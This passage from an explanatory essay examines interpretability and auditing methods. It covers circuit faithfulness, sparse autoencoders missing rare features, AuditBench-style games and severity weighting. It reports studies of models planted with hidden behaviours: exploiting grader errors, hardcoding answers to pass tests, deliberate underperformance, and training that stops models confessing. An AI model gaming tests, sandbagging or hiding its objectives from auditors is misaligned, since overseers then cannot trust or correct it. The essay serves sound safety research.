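where M is the model's score, C is the circuit's, q is the question and q′ is a corrupted version of it. The result is always between 0 and 1. For one marketing question, the model scored −0.04 on the original and −0.16 on the corrupted version, while the circuit scored 0.10. Ordinary faithfulness was 2.15, and the new measure was 0. The limit prevents one input from dominating an average, but it also means that a circuit can't score below 0 however badly it fails, which would be a disadvantage when looking for the worst failures.

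The division problem doesn't undermine the other two studies, because KL divergence and error agreement don't divide by the model's effect and so can't be inflated in this way when that effect is small. Wu and colleagues also found that models often use different circuits for different phrasings of the same task, a variation they don't attribute to the metric. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common. A circuit chosen by averaging over both groups may describe neither well, and one chosen from a single group may fail on the other. Wu and colleagues argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because nobody can test every phrasing.

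### Why sparse autoencoders learn common features first

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem with averages, but it begins during training. An autoencoder has a fixed number of slots, each of which can learn one feature, and training adjusts them to rebuild the model's internal activity. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic minimised a loss of this form:

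loss = average over text of [ squared rebuilding error + λ × total feature activity ]

where λ sets how strongly training discourages activity. Because the loss is an average over ordinary text, a feature's influence depends on how often it occurs.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out the consequences in a simplified model. Suppose that a feature is either present or absent. If the autoencoder has no slot for it, the loss is 1 each time the feature occurs. If it has one, the loss is only λ. Learning a feature that occurs with probability p therefore reduces the average loss by

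p × (1 − λ)

With λ = 0.1, learning a feature that occurs at 1 position in 100 lowers the loss by 0.009. Learning one that occurs at 1 position in a million lowers it by 0.0000009, which is 10,000 times less. An autoencoder with N slots therefore gets the lowest loss by learning the N most common features. The loss has no term for danger, so a rare feature for planning a deception would be learned only after a very large number of harmless ones.

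Adding slots may not solve this. Some concepts vary continuously, like a direction on a compass. Michaud and colleagues explain that an autoencoder can keep reducing its loss by giving such a concept more and more slots, each covering a narrower range, instead of using those slots for rarer concepts. In one simulation with a single feature of this kind, an autoencoder with 100 million slots discovered only 3 million features. They could not establish whether this happens in real models. In some of their tests on artificial data, giving such features extra slots soon stopped reducing the loss, so the problem may be less serious in practice.

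### Which features autoencoders miss

Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet provided early evidence from a production model. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million slots, all of which accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activity. Yet even in the largest, they found features for only about 60% of London boroughs, although the model could list them all. Chemical elements that appeared often in the training text almost always had a feature, while rarely mentioned ones usually did not. As a rough rule, finding a dedicated feature for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion working slots.

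In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the slots were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. This definition can't reliably distinguish a useless slot from a very specialised one, because a slot for something that occurs once in 100 million tokens would probably look dead too.

An autoencoder can represent a concept through a combination of features, even without a dedicated feature for it. Features for "in New York state" and "large city that is not a capital" could together identify New York City. But an auditor who searches a list of features for one labelled "deception" would miss the concept if the autoencoder represents it only as a combination.

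In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, the frequencies of the features ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000. The best design recovered 43% of those features, but it recovered 99.9% when all the features were equally common, so uneven frequency was clearly the main obstacle for this design. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found an example in real images when it tested autoencoders on photographs of birds. Very few of the birds had purple underparts, and the autoencoder did not learn a feature for them. None of the four images that best matched the supposed feature showed the colour.

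The usual scores do little to reveal such gaps. Korznikov and colleagues used activity from real language models to compare ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed some components at random values or kept them close to their random starting points. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and did about as well at editing the model's answers through features.

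Variance can be an even worse guide when a few values in the model are enormous. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that such values can put up to 99.9% of the variation along a single direction. An autoencoder that explained 99.96% of the total variation could still miss 33% of the variation in all the other directions. Weighting features by their effect did not help. When the researchers retrained the autoencoder, an average of 47 of the 50 features with the largest effects had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share of the top 50 features that appeared in both runs from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

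One way to recover more of the rare features is to use larger autoencoders. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that, with suitable settings, larger autoencoders keep the common features found by smaller ones and add progressively rarer ones. They tested this on two models that convert text into lists of numbers. About 70% of the features in an autoencoder with roughly 4,000 slots also appeared in each of five larger ones, the largest of which had about 131,000 slots. This suggests that common features are stable as autoencoders grow. It also implies that the rarest features appear last, and a safety team can't tell in advance how large an autoencoder it needs to find a particular one.

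Another way is to change the training text so that the rare concept is no longer rare. In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), autoencoders trained further on text selected for its relevance to physics captured more of the rare physics terms than autoencoders trained further on general web text. Selecting text has much the same effect as weighting, because it increases p for a whole subject. An auditor could do this for biological weapons or computer hacking, but they would need to know which subject to choose, and a backdoor that responds to an arbitrary phrase may not belong to any subject.

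Changing the training method might help without such knowledge. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, adjust the size of each learning step to compensate for the slow learning of rare features. Their method, BeFOND, detected rare features better than the alternatives on artificial data. On real language models it was better at detecting individual concepts, and its features kept improving as the researchers added slots, while the alternatives mostly levelled off. There is no complete list of the rare features in a real model, so nobody knows how many BeFOND still misses there.

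## Would severity weights change which tools win an auditing game?

In an auditing game, auditors search a model for a planted behaviour. The result is more closely related to harm than a circuit score is, because the auditors have to work out what the model does wrong and when, and a person can judge how harmful that is. For example, a model that agrees with patients who are wrong about their medication could hurt somebody, but nobody could tell that from a list of its attention heads.

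Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the first well-known game in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting errors in the system that graded its answers, and human teams tried to find that objective. Three of the four teams succeeded, according to a review of earlier games by Sheshadri and colleagues. In another game that year, auditors who could only prompt the models failed to identify those deliberately underperforming on tests. Results like these are hard to generalise from. A team that has learned the answer can't play again, and with three successes in four attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 19% to 99%.

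### How AuditBench runs the game

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which can start fresh on every attempt. It has 56 models, four for each of 14 behaviours. Each of the four uses a different combination of the two ways of planting a behaviour, through example conversations or invented documents, and two ways of teaching the model not to confess. In the milder version, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model on conversations from which they had removed the confessions. In the stricter one, which uses a method called KTO, they also trained it against the original confessions.

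The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In all 13 configurations it can use plain chat, which lets it hold long conversations with the model it is auditing and add to that model's standing instructions. In 12 of them it also gets one other tool. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens and then submits its guesses, and a second model judges whether any guess captures the planted behaviour. Each configuration gets 16 runs on each of the 56 models, or 896 in total, so one percentage point is about nine runs.

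Three of the tools take the model out of its usual role as an assistant. Text completion gives it the beginning of a document to continue, without any chat formatting. User sampling makes it write the user's next message instead of its own. Prefilling starts its answer with words the investigator chose. Each also has a "scaffolded" version, in which another model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and the investigator receives all the results.

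Another tool, Petri, turns written scenarios into long conversations with the model. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it in advance and gave the investigator the 50 conversations that scored highest for being concerning or bizarre.

| Tool added to plain chat | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
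| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The winning tool, scaffolded text completion, got most of its lead from models that learned their behaviour from documents. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on those with the milder training against confession and 82.6% on those with the stricter kind. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies only about 31% on models that learned from conversations. The gap is unsurprising, since a model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may well produce another when given the opening lines. In the hardest group, which combined conversations with KTO, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

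### Tools that read the model's internals

Five of the configurations gave the investigator access to the model's internal activity. One used sparse autoencoders. Another used the logit lens, which translates the activity in a middle layer into the words the model would predict from it. A third used activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activity. The remaining two used steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the activity to push the model towards honesty or confessing.

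These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had mild training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had the same mild training but had learned the behaviour from conversations. On the KTO models, they lowered the rate by 3.5 points for those that had learned from documents and 3.8 points for those that had learned from conversations. Activation oracles and steering towards confession each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours, while the logit lens and sparse autoencoders added little for any group.

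Some tools did much better on particular models than on average. For example, some models were trained to be sceptical about regulating AI, but only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. On the model that learned this from documents with mild training, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using plain chat. With sparse autoencoders it succeeded in 8, because features for AI governance and for criticism of governments prompted it to ask about policy. With activation oracles it succeeded in 14. But it succeeded in 15 with scaffolded text completion and also with scaffolded prefilling, neither of which uses the model's internals.

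Another model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped find this behavior, but scaffolded user sampling found it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users from Anthropic when asked to write the user's side of the conversation.

### From evidence to a correct guess

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the investigator's answers, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. The gap arises partly because the investigator often did not use its tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, it never used that tool.

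At other times the investigator had the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One planted behaviour is hardcoding the expected answers so that code passes impossible tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles. Another model becomes much peppier as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

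Tools could also mislead the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on those. When the investigator read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with plain chat. In half of the runs with summaries, it used its questions to test ideas from them, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, which is not one of the 14 planted behaviours.

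Petri's selection rule already works rather like a severity weight, because it favours conversations that look concerning, and its default scenarios mostly offer opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. This is a sensible way to look for disasters, but in AuditBench it used a limited budget to look for dangers that weren't there. An auditor who weights the search by severity can therefore lose recall on everything else if they guess wrong about what is dangerous.

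### What the score counts

Each behaviour supplies 64 of the 896 runs, so each is worth one fourteenth of the score. Growing peppier over a conversation therefore counts as much as putting flaws into reward functions, the code that grades another AI during training. Growing peppier would irritate users, whereas the planted flaws could spoil the training of every model that relied on the code, by letting it collect its reward without doing the task.

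Wrong guesses carry no penalty, and the investigator is instructed to submit close to the maximum of ten guesses and not to discard a candidate merely because another looks stronger. If every report contained ten guesses, at most one of them right, then 100 reports at the winning rate of 58.0% would contain 58 right guesses and 942 wrong ones, and somebody at an AI company would have to check them all. That is about 16 wrong guesses for each right one, compared with about 27 for plain chat.

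The rule can also mark a true finding as wrong. While checking the first version of their models, Sheshadri and colleagues noticed an unplanned fault in about a fifth of the transcripts they scanned. Some KTO models continued past the end of their answer and invented the user's reply. The cause was a bug in the training data, which the researchers fixed before retraining the models and repeating the experiments. An investigator that had reported the fault would have scored nothing for it, because the answer key contains only one item per model.

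Every model in the game also has a planted behaviour, and the instructions tell the investigator so. AuditBench therefore can't measure how often a tool would flag a model that has no hidden behaviour. An auditor who doesn't know whether a model has one needs that false-positive rate, and weighting misses by severity wouldn't provide it.

Pricing both missed errors and false findings can change whether a tool seems worth using. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, tested AI agents on the accounts of invented Brazilian companies with planted errors. They priced a missed error at the expected fine and a false finding at 250 reais of staff time. In one exploratory test on 60 companies, adding an agent to a fixed set of rules produced 9 more correct findings and 123 more false ones. The combination cost slightly less on average than the rules alone, though the difference could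 have been due to chance. It would have cost more if each false finding had cost more than about 581 reais. AuditBench's rule would have credited the additional correct findings without penalizing the false ones.

### Reweighting one behaviour

AuditBench reports enough detail to show how a severity weight could reverse a ranking. Overall, plain chat succeeded in 35.5% of runs and Petri in 30.9%. But Petri did much better on a behaviour called "defers to users", in which the model agrees with people even when they are badly wrong. This may be because Petri holds long conversations, which give the habit more chances to appear. Giving this behaviour enough weight could put Petri ahead of plain chat.

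| | Plain chat | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| All behaviours (896 runs) | 318 | 277 |
| Defers to users (64 runs) | 17 | 41 |
| The other 13 behaviours (832 runs) | 301 | 236 |

Plain chat therefore missed the deferring behaviour 47 times and the others 531 times. Petri missed them 23 and 596 times. If missing the deferring behaviour costs w and any other miss costs 1, the total costs are

plain chat: 531 + 47w

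Petri: 596 + 23w

The two totals are equal when 65 = 24w, so Petri's is lower once w exceeds about 2.7. At w = 10, weighted recall is 32% for plain chat and 44% for Petri.

The weight is only an illustration, and AuditBench gives no indication of how harmful deference is. But 2.7 is modest compared with the NOHARM benchmark's scale, where a moderate harm counts eight times as much as a mild one. The crossing point is also uncertain because there were only 16 runs per model. If the runs are independent, its 95% interval is about 1.1 to 5.5.

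The reversal depends on which behaviour gets extra weight. One model cares about animal welfare and withholds information from users who might harm animals. Petri found this behaviour in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for plain chat. If both behaviours had weight w, plain chat would score 241 + 77w and Petri would score 199 + 78w. Petri would then lead only if w were above 42, and its lead would depend on having one more successful run than plain chat across the two behaviours.

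The same arithmetic works for any two tools. If the leader is ahead by D runs overall and the challenger is ahead by d runs on one behaviour, the challenger wins when the weight on that behaviour exceeds

w = 1 + D/d

Here D is 41 and d is 24. Scaffolded text completion leads plain chat by 202 runs, and no tool can lead another by more than 64 runs on one behaviour. Even if plain chat led by 64 runs on one behaviour, that behaviour would need a weight above about 4.2 to put plain chat ahead. Scaffolded user sampling is only 43 runs behind the winner. If it led by 24 runs on some behaviour, a weight of 2.8 there would put it first. A tool that did at least as well as its rival on every behaviour would keep its lead whatever the weights.

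### How the planting affects the result

These calculations assume that success rates depend only on the tool, but the rates also depend on how the researchers made the models. Averaged over all tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models in AuditBench and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups contained the same 14 behaviours. That gap is wider than the one between plain chat and the best tool.

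Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrow set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that fine-tuning can leave traces that reveal the behaviour. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on web text unrelated to the fine-tuning and averaged the difference in their activity over the first five tokens. Translating this difference into words often revealed the subject of the training. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

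Across 33 models, an AI investigator with this information was more than twice as good as one that could only send prompts at identifying the general purpose of the training, and over 30 times as good at identifying the details. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting, in which the model learns what all the examples have in common and applies it everywhere. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces. A behaviour that a model picks up during ordinary training may leave no such trace.

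How strongly a model shows the behaviour doesn't explain all of this. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks in small models: a set of false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in conversations about the military. They adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tested how well four tools revealed it. Results varied widely between training methods, and the method that made a quirk easiest to find depended on the quirk.

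Szablewski and colleagues also trained fresh models on the answers of the models with planted quirks, a technique called distillation. Activation oracles led to the right answer 41.1% of the time on the original models and 16.3% on the distilled ones. The rate was 5.6% for distilled copies of models that had learned by comparing better and worse answers. They suggest that a copy learns the quirk from ordinary-looking answers and so doesn't inherit the unnatural style of the original training data. Mixing in unrelated data hid quirks less reliably than in the earlier work. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two, made it easier to find in two and made little difference in four.

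A severity weight can't correct for this. If mentioning submarines were harmful, two models that did it equally often would do equal harm and get the same weight, yet a tool could look two or three times better on one than on the other. Petri's break-even weight of 2.7 might have been quite different if Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the same behaviours in another way.

More realistic models are not always harder to audit either. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases that could plausibly hurt patients. One group of models diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women, another chose aggressive treatment for the young, and a third chose low doses for Asian patients. The researchers measured how much of the original model's abilities each of 163 models had kept, and an AI auditor tried to identify the bias. A tool that reads internal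 activity revealed more about the bias in race-bias models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less in gender-bias models that had kept more of their conversational skill. These are correlations, so something else about the training may be responsible.

How much the internal tools helped also depended on the bias. All three helped the auditor with the race bias, but with the age bias, steering towards honesty lowered the auditor's average score by 0.21 on a five-point scale. A hospital that considered underdosing Asian patients the most serious of the three dangers would have more reason to use the internal tools than one mainly worried about age.

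### Testing the tools on natural behaviours

A more direct check is to try the tools on behaviours that nobody planted, but nobody knows the true cause of a natural behaviour, so there is no known answer to score the tools against. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by testing explanations with experiments. A correct explanation should predict what happens when somebody edits the prompt, and anyone can make the edit and check the prediction.

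Their system, CHIVE, works in four steps.

1. It gives a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. An investigating model reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviours.
3. For each behaviour, the investigator edits the prompt in some 10 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A judge checks whether the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

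In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it wrongly described the range of numbers the function returns. The parameter names had apparently misled the model, because the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses after the investigator renamed them to a and b without changing what the code does.

Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a test. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit will change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, they used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by at most 15. They then let the predictor consult a tool that reads the model's activity, and measured the uplift, the improvement over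 reading the conversation alone. One of these tools, a natural-language autoencoder, describes the model's activity at a chosen word in ordinary prose.

There was no uplift. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for 1,294 claims about Gemma, with each of three models as the predictor.

| What the predictor can use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
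| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

The tools didn't help on a second model, Qwen3-8B, either. Allowing more or fewer tool calls made no difference, and neither did an overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to find better prompts and settings.

Karvonen and colleagues think that planted behaviours are easier because they show up as something out of place. If a model is hiding a secret word, an auditor can look for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, and the auditor needs to know which part matters. The tools rarely revealed this. Of 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link for only three.

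In one request for Twitch data, for instance, Gemma copied the channel name "xqc" from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. When asked about the request, the tool described Gemma as thinking of famous streamers, and the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen the name because it belongs to one. The predictor had been closer to the right answer before it consulted the tool.

The contrast with planted behaviours is imperfect because the investigator in AuditBench has to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas in CHIVE it knows the behaviour and has to judge a proposed cause. A tool could be useless for judging causes and still be good at discovering behaviours. Defenders of these tools often say that their value lies in suggesting hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had done this, and gave older Claude models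 only a description of each behaviour. In every case, the model's first three guesses included the tool's explanation in at least 60% of attempts. But this is only four cases, and the researchers accept that finding a planted model's quirk is a different task.

CHIVE also excludes much of what a safety auditor fears. It only includes behaviours that occur in at least 30% of responses to a prompt, so it leaves out a fault that appears once in 10,000 responses to the same prompt. The investigator selects behaviours because they are unexpected, whether or not they are harmful. Some would matter, such as helping an employee get around a safety review, but a story that turns gloomy counts just as much. The tools could only read the model's activity, so the results don't cover steering or ablation. Changing the activity would have come close to running the experiment whose result the tools were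 supposed to predict.

The natural-language autoencoder changed the kind of mistake Opus made, which the area under the curve doesn't show. With the tool, Opus recognised 63% of the edits that mattered, compared with 73% from the conversation alone, and correctly dismissed 81% of the edits that didn't matter, up from 74%. That is about 68 more misses and 43 fewer false alarms, so consulting the tool helped only if a false alarm is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a miss. Someone more worried about misses could lower the threshold for saying that an edit matters. This would probably recover most of the lost detections, because the tool hardly changed how well Opus ranked the claims.

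## How could severity weights be set?

AuditBench shows that a modest weight on one behaviour could put Petri ahead of plain chat, but it offers no way to choose the weight. Manufacturers, accountants and safety engineers have graded errors by their consequences for decades. Some of their methods would transfer to interpretability, but one popular method has a basic flaw that an auditor could easily copy.

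### Defect classes and demerits

If a factory decides whether to accept a batch of products by counting the faults in a sample, a scratch counts as much as a live wire. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999) avoids this by sorting faults into classes. Class A contains the faults of highest concern and has a very small acceptance limit, while classes B and C have larger limits. Because each class has its own limit, nobody has to decide how many scratches equal a live wire. The current edition (2026) keeps the classes and has a special provision for critical faults.

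However, each extra class gives a good batch another chance to fail. A batch with a 95% chance of passing each of three independent limits has only an 86% chance of passing all three.

Other inspectors combine the classes into one score. Engineers in the Bell telephone system were already rating the quality of their equipment numerically in the 1920s, as *A Method of Rating Manufactured Product* (1928) describes, and Dodge and Torrey published a well-known plan for scoring defects in "demerits" in 1956. Ünal, Kaya and Şentürk (2021), in *Development of a New Fabric Grading System with a Demerit Control Chart*, applied the idea to knitted fabric:

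demerits per unit = 9 × critical faults + 3 × major faults + 1 × minor faults

The objection to ordinary fabric fault counts is the same as the one to plain recall, that equal weights give a wrong picture of quality. Weighting faults by severity at 9, 3 and 1 gives a roll with one critical fault the same score as a roll with nine minor ones, but nothing about the fabric determines those weights.

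Chimka and Qilu (2013), in *Assessment of Traditional Demerits and a New Ordinal Alternative*, call demerits theoretically flawed because they assign arbitrary numbers to grades that have only an order. They compared the error rates of demerits with those of a method that uses only the order, and found that the alternative was no more powerful. So arbitrary weights may do little harm when the goal is to detect a change in a production line. But they can change which of two auditing tools scores better.

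### Sampling by the dollar

Financial auditors have a ready-made weight, the amount of money. In monetary-unit sampling, the auditor picks individual dollars at random and examines the whole invoice each dollar belongs to. If an account has 50 invoices of $1,000 and one of $50,000, a randomly chosen invoice has a 2% chance of being the large one, but a randomly chosen dollar has a 50% chance of leading to it. The weight therefore affects which invoices the auditor examines as well as how the results are scored.

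The AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (2021), Australia's version of the international rules, also lets auditors divide an account into groups by value. If 20% of the items make up 90% of the money, an auditor can test a sample of those items and draw a conclusion about that 90%. The auditor needs separate evidence for the other 10%, unless it is too small to matter. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, which applies to audits of American public companies, has auditors set a "tolerable misstatement", the largest total error they can accept in an account. They may then examine every item that could exceed that amount alone, instead of sampling those items. The equivalent for a language model would be to test every time for the few behaviours that could each stop a release, and to sample from the rest.

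Financial auditors also consider more than the size of an error. The PCAOB's rules call for a broader reassessment after a fraud than after an honest error, because fraud may cast doubt on other records. A model that lies to an auditor about something trivial might deserve a high severity weight for the same reason. Small errors can also add up to a large one, and auditors allow for this when they set the tolerable misstatement. A safety auditor who ignored all mild behaviours would not account for their combined effect.

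Both sets of rules treat a missed error as worse than a false alarm, partly because further work usually exposes the false alarm. For many interpretability claims, further work is less likely to do so. But auditors share a problem with interpretability researchers, because sampling recorded debts can't reveal an unrecorded one, however carefully the auditor weights the sample. To find unrecorded sales, auditors have to start from another source, such as shipping documents.

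### Why multiplying ratings goes wrong

Most mechanisms don't come with a price, so an auditor might ask experts to rate them instead. Engineers do this in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team lists the ways in which a product or process could fail and rates each from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect. The team then multiplies the ratings:

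risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The failures with the highest scores get attention first, so very different failures can get the same priority. In an example from *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022), a failure that threatens lives but is easy to detect might score 10 × 6 × 2 = 120, and one that customers barely notice but is very hard to detect might score 2 × 6 × 10 = 120.

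Bowles set out the standard objections at a symposium in 2003 and again in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005). The main one is that the ratings are ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of two ranks has no clear meaning. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, repeat his other points, which are that the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different numbers, and that a one-point change in severity can move the result by 64 points for one failure and by 24 for another with the same starting score.

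Multiplying severity and frequency scores can reverse priorities. Suppose each is scored from 1 to 5, where 1 means one unit of harm or one occurrence a year, and each additional point means a tenfold increase.

| Behaviour | Severity rating | Frequency rating | Product | Harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals a password | 5 (10,000 units) | 1 (once a year) | 5 | 10,000 |
| Uses the wrong unit of measurement | 2 (10 units) | 3 (100 times a year) | 6 | 1,000 |

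Multiplying the ratings puts the wrong unit first, even though the password leak does ten times as much harm. Adding them gives 6 and 5, which is the right order, because the ratings here are logarithms, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities. But this works only if every step on both scales represents the same ratio. A team that rates severity with words such as "moderate" and "serious" can't know whether this is true.

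Risk matrices, the coloured grids that turn a frequency category and a severity category into a priority, have a related weakness. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) reports that typical matrices correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. They can do worse than chance when the severe risks are the rare ones. For example, suppose that frequency and severity run from 0 to 1, and that a matrix rates a risk "medium" if either value is above 0.5 and "low" if neither is. A risk with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 is then medium, and one with 0.375 for both is low. Multiplying frequency by severity, however, gives 0.065 for the medium risk and 0.141 for the low one. If the two values always add up to 0.75, every medium risk is smaller than every low one, so tossing a coin would be better than using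 the matrix. Dangerous behaviours in a language model are probably rarer than harmless quirks, so a matrix could misrank them in the same way.

One reply is to improve the matrix's design. In the Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix*, the cells get bigger as the risk increases, a shape the UK government used in its 2020 National Risk Register. The design usefully improves communication, but members of the public who used it still got seven of 18 comparisons wrong.

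FMEA can also go wrong earlier, when teams list and score the possible failures. Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams analyse how staff use two antibiotics, then compared the results with three years of incident reports. The teams mostly gave the failures severities of 5 to 7 out of 10, while the staff who reported similar incidents recorded no harm or minor harm. This doesn't prove the teams wrong, because they were scoring the harm a failure could cause, and there were only 22 relevant incidents. More worryingly, seven of the 22 were omitted doses, the most common type of incident, and neither team had listed them as a possible failure.

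### Putting severity first

The car industry responded to Bowles's criticism mainly by no longer multiplying the ratings. Since 2019, its FMEA handbook has offered a table that assigns each combination of ratings a high, medium or low "action priority". Severity influences the priority most and detection least. Of Barsalou's two failures that scored 120, the one that threatens lives gets a high priority and the other a low one. Franceschini and Galetto (2001), in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*, had already proposed another way to rank failures without converting the ratings into artificial numbers.

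Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026), in *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, tested the car industry's table on cancer treatment. Nine physicists from different centres rated 63 ways radiotherapy could go wrong. The traditional method selected a failure if its multiplied score was in the top quarter or its severity was at least 8. The new method selected failures with a medium or high action priority. Because the physicists never fully agreed, the researchers combined their ratings in three ways.

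| How the ratings were combined | Selected by the traditional method | Selected by the table |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all nine | 24 | 8 |
| Highest rating from anyone | 30 | 38 |
| Lowest occurrence, highest severity, average detection | 30 | 7 |

Rangel and colleagues preferred the table, which they found easier to use and less affected by disagreement between raters. But the table selected anywhere from 7 to 38 failures depending on how they combined the ratings, which doesn't fit the second claim very well. Under the combination they adopted, the table also left out 11 failures with a severity of 9, including one in which the planning software fails to update the dose after somebody changes the beam energy. The table probably left these failures out because they had low occurrence ratings. In the car industry's table, a failure with a severity of 8 has a low priority if its occurrence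 rating is 1, no matter how hard it is to detect. Because a low occurrence rating can outweigh high severity even in a table that puts severity first, an auditor who never wants to drop a severe behaviour needs a separate rule, like the severity threshold in the traditional method.

Averaging experts' scores can hide a serious problem that only one of them saw. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, another FMEA of cancer treatment, individual raters in one group gave multiplied scores as high as 320, but the highest average was 207.

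### Severity grades in AI

AI companies and regulators already grade severity, but mostly for incidents or whole models. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models gives companies two days to first report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 for serious damage to property. The code also calls for companies to define risk tiers, mainly by a model's capabilities. OpenAI used two levels for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. Petri instead grades individual conversations by how concerning they are.

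Neither MIB nor AuditBench uses any of these grades in its scores. Adding them would be easier for AuditBench, because a person could grade each of its planted behaviours. For a circuit benchmark, someone would first have to work out which behaviours a component takes part in, and one component can take part in several. For instance, the heads shared by the Latin trigger and ordinary German have no single severity.

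### How far judges agree

An audit will probably use human experts, other language models or both to grade behaviours. Researchers measure agreement between graders with statistics such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which are 1 when graders agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

People agree fairly well about whether a behaviour is present, but less well about how severe it is. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests AI systems for undesirable behaviour, pairs of human annotators had a kappa of 0.76, and a model judge had a kappa of 0.71 with the humans. In *DisaBench* (2026), which tests language models for harms to disabled people, four annotators had an alpha of only 0.43 to 0.56 on the severity of prompts. One annotator's typical rating was 2 and another's was 4, but their rankings of the harm categories were almost identical, with a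 correlation of 0.99. Annotators may agree less about particular cases, since they gave their highest ratings to categories close to their own experience of disability, and in 27% of cases they disagreed about whether a response was harmful at all.

This is a problem for weighted recall, which requires knowing how many times worse one behaviour is than another, but less so for a method that needs only a ranking or a few broad tiers. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) supports the case for tiers. Most disagreements among its raters were about whether an output was mildly harmful or not harmful at all, and they hardly ever placed the same output at opposite ends of the scale.

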